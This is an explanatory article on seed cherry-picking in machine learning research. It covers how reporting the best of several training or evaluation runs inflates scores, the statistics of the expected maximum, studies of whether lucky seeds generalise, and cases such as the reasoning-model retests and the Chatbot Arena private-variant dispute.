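# Cherry-picking random seeds and runs when reporting machine learning results

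## What is seed cherry-picking, and when is it legitimate to choose the best run?

Machine learning researchers rank their systems by scores on standard tests, such as the share of photographs that a program labels correctly. Training a system again with the same code and data usually gives a slightly different score, because training involves random choices. Seed cherry-picking means running a method several times and reporting the best result without disclosing the rest.

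Suppose a team trains an image classifier ten times, changing only the random seed. The ten models label 81.2, 80.6, 82.9, 81.0, 79.8, 81.5, 80.9, 81.7, 80.3 and 81.1 percent of the test images correctly. The best existing method, the baseline, scores 81.6. The team reports 82.9 and claims an improvement. The 82.9 is a real result, but the ten runs average 81.1, eight of them scored below the baseline, and a reader who trains the classifier once will probably score below it too.

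The practice has several names. *Questionable practices in machine learning* (Leech and colleagues, 2024) lists it as the "golden seed". *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) uses "seed cherry-picking" for reporting the best score across seeds rather than the mean. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) uses "seed hacking", by analogy with p-hacking in statistics, and defines it more narrowly as picking a few seeds that make a new method look better than its baseline when it is no better.

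*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as disclosing one item while withholding others that would be preferable under an agreed criterion. The paper studies explanations of a model's decisions, not training runs, but its definition also applies to runs. Readers tend to assume that a single reported score comes from a typical run, and reporting the best run without saying so violates that assumption. Choosing a run by a different rule is not cherry-picking if the paper states the rule and follows it.

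### What a random seed controls

A computer produces "random" numbers by feeding a starting number, the random seed, into a fixed formula. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

In a training run, meaning one complete training of a model, the random seed determines the network's initial weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the order of the training examples. It also determines which units are switched off at each step by dropout, a technique for reducing overfitting, and how augmentation crops or flips each image. Training adjusts the weights gradually from their initial values, so a different seed leads to a different finished model. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, points out that researchers have no intuition for why one seed should beat another, so they usually try several.

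A program may also use a seed to split the data. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) calls this the "data seed" and varies it separately from the model's seed, since a new split changes both the examples used to train the model and those used to test it. Some methods involve no randomness. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, scored the same under every seed in the experiments in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, so its users have no lucky run to pick.

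Chance enters again when researchers test a finished model. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and usually draws one at random, so two evaluation runs (complete tests) of the same model can give different answers and scores. A seed fixes those draws. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word or fragment, so there is no sampling seed.

Even so, a fixed seed does not guarantee identical results. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic, split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which they combine the pieces can change. The order matters because computers round after each addition. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Over a long training run, these rounding differences can add up to a different model. In *Non-Determinism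 in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) set three seeds and got reproducible random numbers, but later calculations still differed. According to *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022), Morin and Willetts traced about 74% of the variation in test accuracy to the GPU alone.

Software has since gained deterministic settings, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) cautions that they work only across GPUs of the same design. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, tested six image generators and found that an exact replay reproduced the image bit for bit, but generating the same image in a batch with others usually changed it, sometimes drastically. For one model using greedy decoding, which involves no sampling seed, similarity to the original fell to 0.229, where 1 means identical. Engineers can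 force a fixed order of addition. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that one way of doing this slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, and lists DeepSeek-V4 as a frontier model whose training is deterministic from end to end.

A seed printed in a paper's appendix therefore protects readers less than it seems to. It may not reproduce the reported score on other hardware. If it does, that shows the run took place but reveals nothing about any other runs the team left out. Similarly, Hinns and colleagues point out that reproducing a reported explanation does not rule out selective disclosure.

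### Hidden selection and its look-alikes

*Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2018) quotes the textbook procedure from Christopher Bishop. Researchers train models on a training set, compare them on a validation set and pick one, then measure that model on a test set they have not used until then.

This procedure allows choosing the best run. If the team in the example had compared its ten models on validation images, found that the sixth was best, and tested only that one, it would have reported 81.5. The test images would have played no part in the choice, so 81.5 is a fair estimate for the sixth model. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017), a guide to the automatic tuning of problem-solving programs, gives the same rule: select the best of several tuning runs on training data, then test only the winner,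 because selecting on test data amounts to "peeking". In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error in a simulator, researchers often have no data set to divide. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends dividing the seeds instead, using some for tuning and others for evaluation. It also notes that readers can almost never find out which seeds were used for which purpose.

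A team that trains once and prints 80.6 is not cherry-picking either. It has no other scores to hide. One run is a poor guide to the method, but luck could have pushed it up or down, whereas the maximum of ten leans upward every time. (If only the lucky teams publish, the literature leans upward anyway, without anyone having hidden a run.)

Averages can be cherry-picked too. The three best runs in the example average 82.0, still above the baseline, and a paper could print that figure with an error bar and the label "mean of three seeds". *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) criticized researchers for selecting their top few trials in this way. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, researchers simulated this with 500 runs of a single method. They drew ten at random, kept the best three as the "proposed method", and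 drew another three at random as the "baseline". For ordinary training, the proposed method counted as superior in 345 of 1,000 repetitions under a common rule of thumb (the error bars must not overlap), although the two methods were the same. Rerunning a failed run with a new seed, without reporting it, also biases the average in the method's favor. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists this as a common error, because the failure may be how the method really behaves.

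### Is the seed a setting to tune?

Researchers disagree about whether they should choose a seed, even if they disclose the choice. Bethard thinks they should tune the seed on validation data because he considers it a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate. He sorts the uses of seeds in language research into five kinds, three safe and two risky, and counts how often each occurs.

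| Use | What the researcher does | Bethard's verdict | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model selection | Tries several seeds and keeps the model that does best on validation data | Safe | 12 |
| Ensemble creation | Trains with several seeds and lets the models vote | Safe | 13 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Shows how far scores move with the seed | Safe | 12 |
| Single fixed seed | Trains with one arbitrary seed, often "for replicability" | Risky | 24 |
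| Performance comparison | Varies only the seed and compares two methods' score distributions | Risky | 24 |

The counts come from a June 2021 search of the ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers. Bethard looked for articles that contained both "random seed" and "neural network", read the 85 that qualified, and assigned each to one main category. He judged that 48 of the 85 contain a risky use.

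Bethard calls the single fixed seed and seed-only comparisons "risky" for reasons other than cherry-picking, and neither practice requires anyone to hide a run. He argues that a single fixed seed leaves a setting untuned, so it tends to *understate* what a design can do, and that it doesn't guarantee replication. Seed-only comparisons, in his view, sample too narrowly, because a family of models includes every learning rate and layer size, and varying the seed alone covers a small, biased slice of it. The survey could not have detected hidden runs, because an article whose author tried ten seeds and mentioned one would look just like an honest article with a single fixed seed.

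*Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them* (Weng, 2021) rejects what Bethard recommends. Weng uses the term Post-Selection for training many networks and reporting only the one with the lowest error. He considers this improper whether the choice relies on test data or validation data. He compares it to a teacher who gives a whole class a mock exam and publishes only the top mark.

The lowest of many validation errors is low partly by luck, so a paper that reports it as the expected error makes the model look better than it is. *Data Deletions in AI Papers in Science since 2015* (Weng, 2021) treats choosing a model on validation data as part of training, so the score from that step is not a test. This objection does not apply to researchers who then measure the chosen model on fresh test data. Weng argues that they should still test every trained network, including those that did badly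 in validation, and report the average, because a typical user cannot control the luck of the seed.

Weng (2024), in *Misconduct in Post-Selections and Deep Learning*, states this position mathematically as the "Lost Luck" theorem. If *n* trained networks have validation errors *e*₁ to *e*ₙ, the single number that minimises the equally weighted sum of squared distances to those errors is their mean, (*e*₁ + … + *e*ₙ)/*n*. Weng takes this mean as the best forecast of any network's error on new data, including the luckiest network's. He therefore wants papers to report the mean along with the minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum of the errors.

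The weak step in Weng's argument is the equal weighting, which Weng adopts "in the absence of further information" even though the validation scores provide some. If a network's rank on validation data is positively correlated with its rank on new data, the winner should do better than average on new data, though not as well as its validation score suggests. In seven language tasks that Reimers and Gurevych examined, the rank correlation between validation and test scores ranged from about zero to 0.42, so much of the winner's advantage was lost on the test data, but some of it remained in most of the tasks.

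### One model or a method?

Much of the disagreement goes away once a paper makes clear what its score describes. Reimers and Gurevych distinguish a *model*, one particular set of trained weights, from a *learning approach*, the whole procedure that produced it. A company that trains ten models, ships the one that does best on validation data and publishes that model's test score has described its product correctly, because the customer receives the same weights, including any benefit from a lucky seed. An average over the nine discarded models would describe models the customer can't buy, although Weng has a point that the customer may want to know what they cost.

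A research paper more often recommends a recipe. Its readers will train their own models with their own seeds, so they need to know the average and the spread. Reimers and Gurevych showed that a single best run is a poor basis for comparing recipes, even when it is properly chosen on validation data. For each of seven tasks, they trained 100,000 models with identical code and split them into two groups, as if they came from competing methods. They repeatedly took the best of 50 models from each group on validation data and compared the two on the test set. A significance test with the usual 5% threshold should have found a difference in about 5% of these comparisons, but it found one in 9% to 29%, depending on the task. The test correctly detected differences between individual models, but it would be wrong to conclude that one recipe was better, because both groups used the same one.

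That result limits Bethard's advice but doesn't refute it. He recommends tuning the seed to compare the best models that two designs can yield. To compare whole families of models, he recommends using many models that differ in all their hyperparameters. Tuning the seed becomes a problem when a paper uses it to support a conclusion about whole families.

There is almost no justification for choosing the best seed when a system draws new random numbers each time someone uses it. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* advises against ever tuning the seed of such solvers. It says in a footnote that tuning could work if every future use kept the same seed, but that the risk of misuse outweighs the benefit. The same applies to a language model that samples its answers. Its users get new samples each time, so the best of several evaluation runs doesn't represent the model they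 use or the method behind it.

Differentially private training is a different kind of exception. It adds random noise so that outsiders cannot tell whose data went into the model, and the seed determines that noise. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* accepts that in other settings it may be reasonable to pick the seed that yields the best model, since that is the model people use. In private training, selecting the seed by any rule that an attacker could repeat makes the noise more predictable and breaks the privacy guarantee.

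The 82.9 in the opening example overstates the method's performance, because it is 1.8 points above the average run. It is also suspect as a score for the third model, because the team used the test images to choose that model and has no unused data left to evaluate it. Disclosing the other nine runs would end the concealment, but the team would still need new images to get an unbiased score for the third model.

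## How much does picking the best run raise a score, and is the lucky model really better?

In the opening example, the best of ten runs scored 1.8 points above the average. Some gap is inevitable, and anyone who knows the number of runs and how widely the scores vary can estimate its size in advance.

### The expected best of *k* runs

Suppose the runs are independent and their scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the spread across runs. On average, the highest of *k* scores is then

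*m* + *c*(*k*) · *s*

where *c*(*k*) depends only on the number of runs.

With two runs, the higher score equals their average plus half the distance between them. Two normally distributed scores with standard deviation *s* are 2*s*/√π, or about 1.13*s*, apart on average, so the higher one is on average about 0.56*s* above the mean.

For more runs, the calculation starts with Φ(*z*), the chance that a single run scores below *m* + *z*·*s*. Because the runs are independent, all *k* score below that level with probability Φ(*z*)^*k*. Differentiating gives the probability density of the best run, *k*·φ(*z*)·Φ(*z*)^(*k*−1), where φ is the bell curve. The factor *c*(*k*) is the average value of *z* under this density. It has no simple formula for large *k*, but a computer can evaluate the integral, and the mathematics blogger John D. Cook gives short code for this.

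| Runs (*k*) | *c*(*k*) | Expected best if *m* = 90.70 and *s* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 90.81 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 90.93 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91.01 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 91.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 91.20 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 91.31 |

The factor grows more slowly as runs are added. The first ten runs raise the expected best score to 1.54 standard deviations above the average, and the next ninety add only 0.97, so a team can get most of the benefit of cherry-picking without a huge computing budget. The ten scores in the opening example have a standard deviation of 0.84, so the best of them should beat the average by about 1.3 points. It actually beat the average by 1.8 points, which was luckier than usual.

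The last column of the table uses measurements from Picard (2021), *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*. Picard trained a small image classifier with 500 different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The average accuracy was 90.70%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 percentage points, and the best seed reached 91.41%. That is 0.1 percentage points above the expected maximum of 500 runs. A normal distribution would produce a maximum at least that high about one time in ten, so chance could explain the result even if no seed has special properties.

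Picard then shortened the training to about 30 seconds per run and tried 10,000 seeds. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a mean of 90.02% and a standard deviation of 0.23. The formula gives 90.91% for the best run, slightly more than he found. He notes that computer vision researchers widely treat a difference of 1.8 points as significant, and that some selective venues would accept it as an argument for publication.

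The differences were smaller on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Picard fine-tuned three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each. The standard deviations were 0.08 to 0.11 points, and each network's best and worst runs differed by 0.37 to 0.46 points. Each network's best score was within 0.02 points of the formula's value. Picard thinks these figures understate the variation, because all 50 runs of a network started from the same pretrained weights in every layer except the last.

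The formula fails when scores are far from normally distributed. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* reports 500 runs of fine-tuning an image model without privacy noise. The average was 98.32% and the worst run 98.17%, but the best run reached only 98.33%, where the formula would give 98.38%. Most runs were already close to a ceiling, so picking the best gained almost nothing. For a different network trained from scratch in the same paper, the best of 500 runs scored 79.64%, almost exactly the formula's 79.63%.

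### Searching for lucky seeds by accident

Researchers can, in effect, try many seeds without meaning to. They adjust a setting, rerun the training, keep the change if the score goes up, and repeat. Picard points out that even a change with no real effect alters the course of training and so amounts to trying another seed. By the formula, a researcher who makes 20 useless changes and keeps the best result gains about 1.9 standard deviations, and may believe that the last change helped.

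Picard extends the argument to the whole field. The major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year, which is comparable to the number of seeds in his largest experiment, and reviewers are more likely to accept papers with high scores. He concludes that many published results are probably overstated, though he also says that the methods clearly work. His experiments measure how much a lucky seed can raise a score, but not how often published scores benefited from one.

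Even a few runs can produce an apparent gain when a method has no reliable effect. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines ways to improve a model by training it further on its own output. One of them, based on majority voting, changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three seeds. The average change is close to zero, but a team that reported only the first seed would have claimed a four-point gain.

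### Small data sets

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* measured the inflation on 1,965 tabular data sets, such as spreadsheets of patients or loan applicants, where a model must sort the rows into two classes. The study scored models by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

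Logistic regression showed no inflation with any number of seeds because it gives the same model each time. For random forests, which combine many randomly grown decision trees, reporting the best seed instead of the average raised AUC by 0.012 with 5 seeds, 0.016 with 10, 0.021 with 25, 0.024 with 50 and 0.026 with 100. Dividing each figure by *c*(*k*) gives between 0.010 and 0.011, so the increase closely follows the normal formula, as if the scores on an average data set had a spread of about 0.01.

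A separate experiment in the same study found an inflation of 0.045 for the best of ten seeds, almost three times the 0.016 from the other experiment, with an increase on 92% of the data sets. The study does not explain the difference. The lower figure is safer to use for random forests because it belongs to a consistent series and the study identifies the algorithm behind it.

The inflation is much smaller with more data. In a third experiment, picking the best of ten seeds added 0.137 to the score with 50 rows, 0.059 with 2,000, 0.007 with 5,000 and 0.005 with 10,000. The study concludes that seed inflation effectively vanishes at 5,000 rows, and attributes the decline to noise that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of rows. Scaling the 2,000-row gain by that rule gives about 0.037 at 5,000 rows, well above the measured 0.007. Some of the sudden drop may come from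 a switch at that point from 239 data sets to 152 larger ones. The evidence that cherry-picking raises scores little on large tables is good, but the threshold of 5,000 rows is less certain.

### Keeping the best three of ten

The formula also shows why averaging only the best runs is misleading. The best three of ten normally distributed scores average 1.07 standard deviations above the mean. They also tend to lie close together, so their error bar is small, which makes the method look stable.

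In the simulation described earlier, from *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, runs selected this way won 345 of 1,000 comparisons under the error-bar rule when there was no privacy noise. They won 141 under a paired t-test, which checks whether the differences between matched runs are large and consistent enough to be unlikely by chance. Without selection, a test with the usual 5% error rate should produce about 50 wins, though this is only a rough guide for the error-bar rule, which has no fixed error rate. With the strongest privacy noise tested, the counts rose to 402 under the error-bar rule and 191 under the t-test.

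These counts show how often selection produces a "significant" result, but not how large the false improvement is. The comparison without privacy noise used the fine-tuned model described above, whose best run beat its average by 0.01 points. Statistical significance depends on the size of a difference relative to the spread of scores, so cherry-picking can produce a significant win that is too small to matter in practice.

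In private training, choosing a seed also breaks the privacy guarantee. The guarantee limits how much one person's data can change the probability of getting any particular trained model, and that limit no longer holds once an attacker can work out the noise.

### Does the luck carry over to new data?

A high score could mean that a seed produced a better model, or that an equally good model happened to suit the test examples. To distinguish these explanations, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks with the same settings and different seeds. He split the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other.

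After a full-length training of 64 passes through the data, the network that scored best on the first half of the test set was no better than average on the second half. The top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Given the spread in scores, their lead on the first half, which was used to choose them, would be roughly 0.25 points.

Jordan attributes the result to the limited size of the test set. Each network gets some of the difficult images right and others wrong, almost as if it tossed a separate biased coin for each image. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. A network that happens to get unusually many of these images right scores high on this test set, but its luck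 doesn't carry over to new images.

This account also predicts the amount of variation accurately. If *p*ᵢ is the share of networks that misclassify image *i*, independent errors on *n* images produce a variance of Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*n*². For CIFAR-10, that gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan used the small excess to estimate that the networks' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

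How much picking the best run helps depends on the spread of test scores, *s*, and the spread of true accuracy, *q*. If both are roughly normal, a lucky run keeps on average a fraction *q*²/*s*² of its lead on new data. For Jordan's fully trained networks, this fraction is about 5%. The best of 100 runs would lead by 0.37 points on the test set and by about 0.02 points on new images. The table applies the same calculation to Jordan's other estimates, including those for two sizes of the language model BERT fine-tuned to recognize whether two sentences mean the same thing.

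| Networks | Spread of test scores (*s*) | Spread of true accuracy (*q*) | Share of a lucky lead that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86% |
| BERT-Base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7% |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86% |

Choosing a seed for either of the two networks with a low share mostly exploits noise. But after only four passes, some CIFAR-10 networks have learned more than others, and fine-tuning BERT-Large is so unstable that some runs go badly wrong. In those cases, picking a good run does produce a better model. This partly supports Bethard's case for tuning the seed on validation data, but only where training is unstable or unfinished.

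Jordan found another exception, which occurs when the test images are of a different kind from the training images. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs. Their true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and by 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Among 50 such networks, the best and worst on sketches would typically differ by more than one point, despite being almost equally good on photographs.

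Picking the seed that does best on validation data may barely improve test results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini language model. The researchers trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and picked the one with the lowest validation loss, a measure of error. Compared with the median seed, this reduced test loss by 0.008 on average, with a median reduction of 0.003. The seed with the best test result was often much better than the one they picked, but they had no legitimate way to identify it beforehand.

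*Which Leakage Types Matter?* assumes that seed differences in random forests are pure noise and acknowledges that it did not verify this. Jordan's results make the assumption plausible for stable training, but he didn't study random forests.

### When the lucky model really is different

Models with nearly the same accuracy can still differ greatly. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the seed. All reached about 99.5% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points. They then measured certified robustness, the share of images for which a program can prove that no small change to the pixels will alter the network's answer. For one size of change, certified robustness averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. The best and worst seeds differed by as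 much as 83 points.

The small test set can't explain this. Le and Cao used 100 images, and if the result on each image were an independent coin toss, a network's score would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points. When they split the images into two groups of 50, the networks' scores on the two groups correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the size of the pixel change, so a digit network that was robust on one group was almost certain to be robust on the other.

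Luck carried over less reliably in their second task, recognizing frost in photographs of Mars, where the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Le and Cao conclude that whether a lucky seed generalizes depends heavily on the data set. The small number of test images may partly explain the lower correlations. For most sizes of pixel change, the spread across the Mars networks was only 5 to 6 points, little more than chance alone could produce, so a high correlation was unlikely. With ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. The experiment shows that the digit networks truly differ, but how much the Mars networks differ remains unclear.

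Le and Cao still advise against picking the most robust seed, because they regard it as tuning after the test and doubt that such a model has learned the structure of its task. Their objection is stronger for a claim about a training method than for a single product, since a robustness certificate applies to one set of weights. The spread across seeds is a serious problem for claims about methods. Le and Cao examined 11 papers that claimed to improve certified robustness and gave no confidence intervals. The largest gain was 9.85 points, about a third of the digit networks' standard deviation.

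Image generators show a similar pattern. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same generator with 25 seeds and produced ten sets of images from each network. They scored each set by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs; lower is better. The networks' average scores had a mean of 34.74 and a standard deviation of 0.44, while scores for different sets from the same network varied by only 0.14. The difference therefore lies mostly in the networks, so a lucky one will continue to score better when it generates new images.

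The advantage also partly persists when the networks are used with guidance, a common technique that steers each image more strongly toward the requested category. Dufour and colleagues found that the rankings of the 25 networks with and without guidance had a correlation of 0.73, although eight networks moved by at least five places. Early results were less predictive. For generators of four sizes, the ranking after 200,000 training steps had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.61 with the ranking after two million, so a team can't reliably identify a lucky seed early and stop training the others.

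The difference between seeds is large when measured in computing time. For the largest generator, the luckiest seed reached in one million steps a score that took the unluckiest two million. For the two smallest, the luckiest seed was 1.25 times as fast. Dufour and colleagues warn that if a paper claims a 1.3-fold speed-up from a single seed, luck could produce a similar gain without any change to the code.

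## How far has the choice of runs distorted published results?

Most of the available evidence of selection is indirect, and so weaker than a script that searches for good seeds, a log of discarded runs or an admission by someone involved. Researchers rerun a method many times and find that the published improvement is smaller than the spread across runs. Luck could then explain the improvement, but this doesn't show that the team selected runs deliberately, because it could have honestly trained once or searched seeds by accident in the way Picard described. Bethard's survey could not detect hidden runs, and none of the studies below measures how often researchers knowingly hide them.

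### Early warnings from reinforcement learning

Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017) studied deep reinforcement learning, which is reinforcement learning with neural networks, in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*. They noted that several well-known code bases included routines for finding the best random seed, and gave as an example a script in rllab, a public library that they used themselves. We can't tell from the script whether any published score came from such a search, or whether the researchers who ran it disclosed doing so.

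*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, which has three authors in common with that paper, called the selection of top trials "not uncommon" and cited as examples a 2016 paper by Mnih and colleagues and a 2017 paper by Wu and colleagues. It did not say whether the two papers disclosed the selection. If they did, nothing was hidden, but their averages were still biased upward.

The same researchers tested how far seeds alone could move an average. They trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with an algorithm called TRPO (trust region policy optimization), changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves, which plot reward against training time, in each group. The two averages differed significantly (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). Islam and colleagues report the same two figures, so the papers almost certainly describe one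 experiment rather than a replication. On a second task, a hopping robot, the two groups did not differ significantly (t = 2.22, p = 0.18).

Averaging five runs therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison. A team could have presented the better five as its new method and the worse five as the baseline, and published a convincing pair of curves for the same algorithm. It could also have done this by chance, without intending to mislead.

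The experiment provides little evidence of how often two groups of runs of the same algorithm would differ significantly. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and the papers give only one split per task, which isn't enough to estimate a rate. Islam and colleagues say that they grouped the runs at random. This matters because comparing the best five with the worst five would usually produce a significant difference for any algorithm. The p-value is also hard to interpret, because the published figures are averages of tests along the whole learning curve, where neighboring points are far from independent. An ordinary t-test on two groups of five would give a p of about 0.00002 for a t of 9.09.

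Islam and colleagues also found that many papers reported only the highest average reward that a method reached at any point in training. Selecting the best moment in training exaggerates a method's performance in much the same way as selecting the best run. In their own TRPO experiments on the hopping robot, the average reward was 2,421 and the highest average was 3,476.

### Language models and gains within the noise

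Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained text classifiers with 100 seeds each to judge the sentiment of financial news, spot false political claims and answer yes-or-no questions. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. For transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, the standard deviation of F1 across seeds exceeded 0.07 in nine of eleven combinations of model and task. Published papers had declared one transformer better than another based on differences of 0.008, 0.013 and 0.017. None of the papers on which Yuan and Zobel based their study reported the effect of varying the seed.

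These spreads probably exaggerate the uncertainty in the published scores. For each task, Yuan and Zobel used one learning rate for all the transformers instead of tuning it for each model, and an unsuitable learning rate can make some runs fail. Even the steadiest transformer, T5 on the yes-or-no questions, had a standard deviation of 0.020, which is larger than all three published differences. Yuan and Zobel think it likely that some researchers try seeds until they get a good result, but their experiment does not test this.

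Chance also affects the testing of a finished model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small open models that work through mathematics problems step by step, using 20 seeds for each. The seeds changed only how the models sampled their answers. One of the tests, AIME'24, has 30 competition questions, so each extra correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

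Hochlehnert and colleagues describe the standard deviation across seeds as 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure can hardly be a standard deviation. If a model's answers are independent draws, the standard deviation on a 30-question test such as AIME'24 is at most 0.5/√30, or 9.1 points, reached when the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. In their own results from ten seeds per model, no standard deviation on AIME'24 exceeds 8.9 points. Fifteen points makes more sense as the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Across 20 runs that gap averages about 3.7 standard deviations, so a 15-point gap would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4 points.

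Reporting only the best of several evaluation runs can mislead readers. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. By the formula for the best of *k* runs, its best score in ten runs would be about 36.1%. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested nine models that other teams had made by training this one further with reinforcement learning, and only two averaged more than 36.1%. A team could therefore have matched most of these models by testing the original ten times and keeping the best score. The gain would not carry over to new questions, because the model is the same in every run.

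The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten seeds for the original model and seven of its descendants. It leaves out two descendants trained mainly to give shorter answers.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | Verdict of Hochlehnert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (original) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | No significant gain |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | No significant gain |
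| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | No significant gain |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | No significant gain |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | Modest gain, not significant on AIME'25 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | Modest gain, not significant on AIME'25 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | Significant gain across benchmarks |

Hochlehnert and colleagues stress that the improvements on AIME'24 all fall within the range of the original model's own runs. That is a good reason to distrust comparisons of single runs, but it is too strict a test for averages of ten runs, which vary much less. The original model's average has a standard error of only 4.8/√10, or 1.5 points, which is how DeepScaleR can fall within the range and still be better. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME'24 is about 2.6 standard errors, more than seeds alone would usually produce, although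 its lead shrinks to 1.7 points on the 2025 questions.

Luck with seeds also can't explain every failure to replicate. The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, but the retest found no significant improvement. According to Hochlehnert and colleagues, each published Open-RS score on AIME'24 was averaged over 32 generations, which removes most of the sampling noise. Differences in equipment and set-up are a more likely cause. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters, one Open-RS model's score on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points.

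Some methods held up well. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions written by a stronger model raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, renamed OpenThinker, from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME'24 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME'25. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains in plainer Qwen models, though most of these gains were smaller than those Qwen's developers had achieved by ordinary instruction tuning.

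### Testing many private models and publishing one

The best-documented case of selective publication involves different models rather than different seeds. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models by having users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested several private variants there and published only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Including the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks raises Meta's total to 43. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

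They also tried the tactic themselves. They submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Then they submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, picking the best of 20 variants raised the expected score by about 50 points. (A summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't fit.)

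LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, disputed much of this. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* states that any provider may test private variants, within the site's capacity, and that the rules had been public since March 2024. It attributes the 100-point figure to a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen variance. LMArena estimated the selection effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new users vote on the released model. If a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to mark the model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

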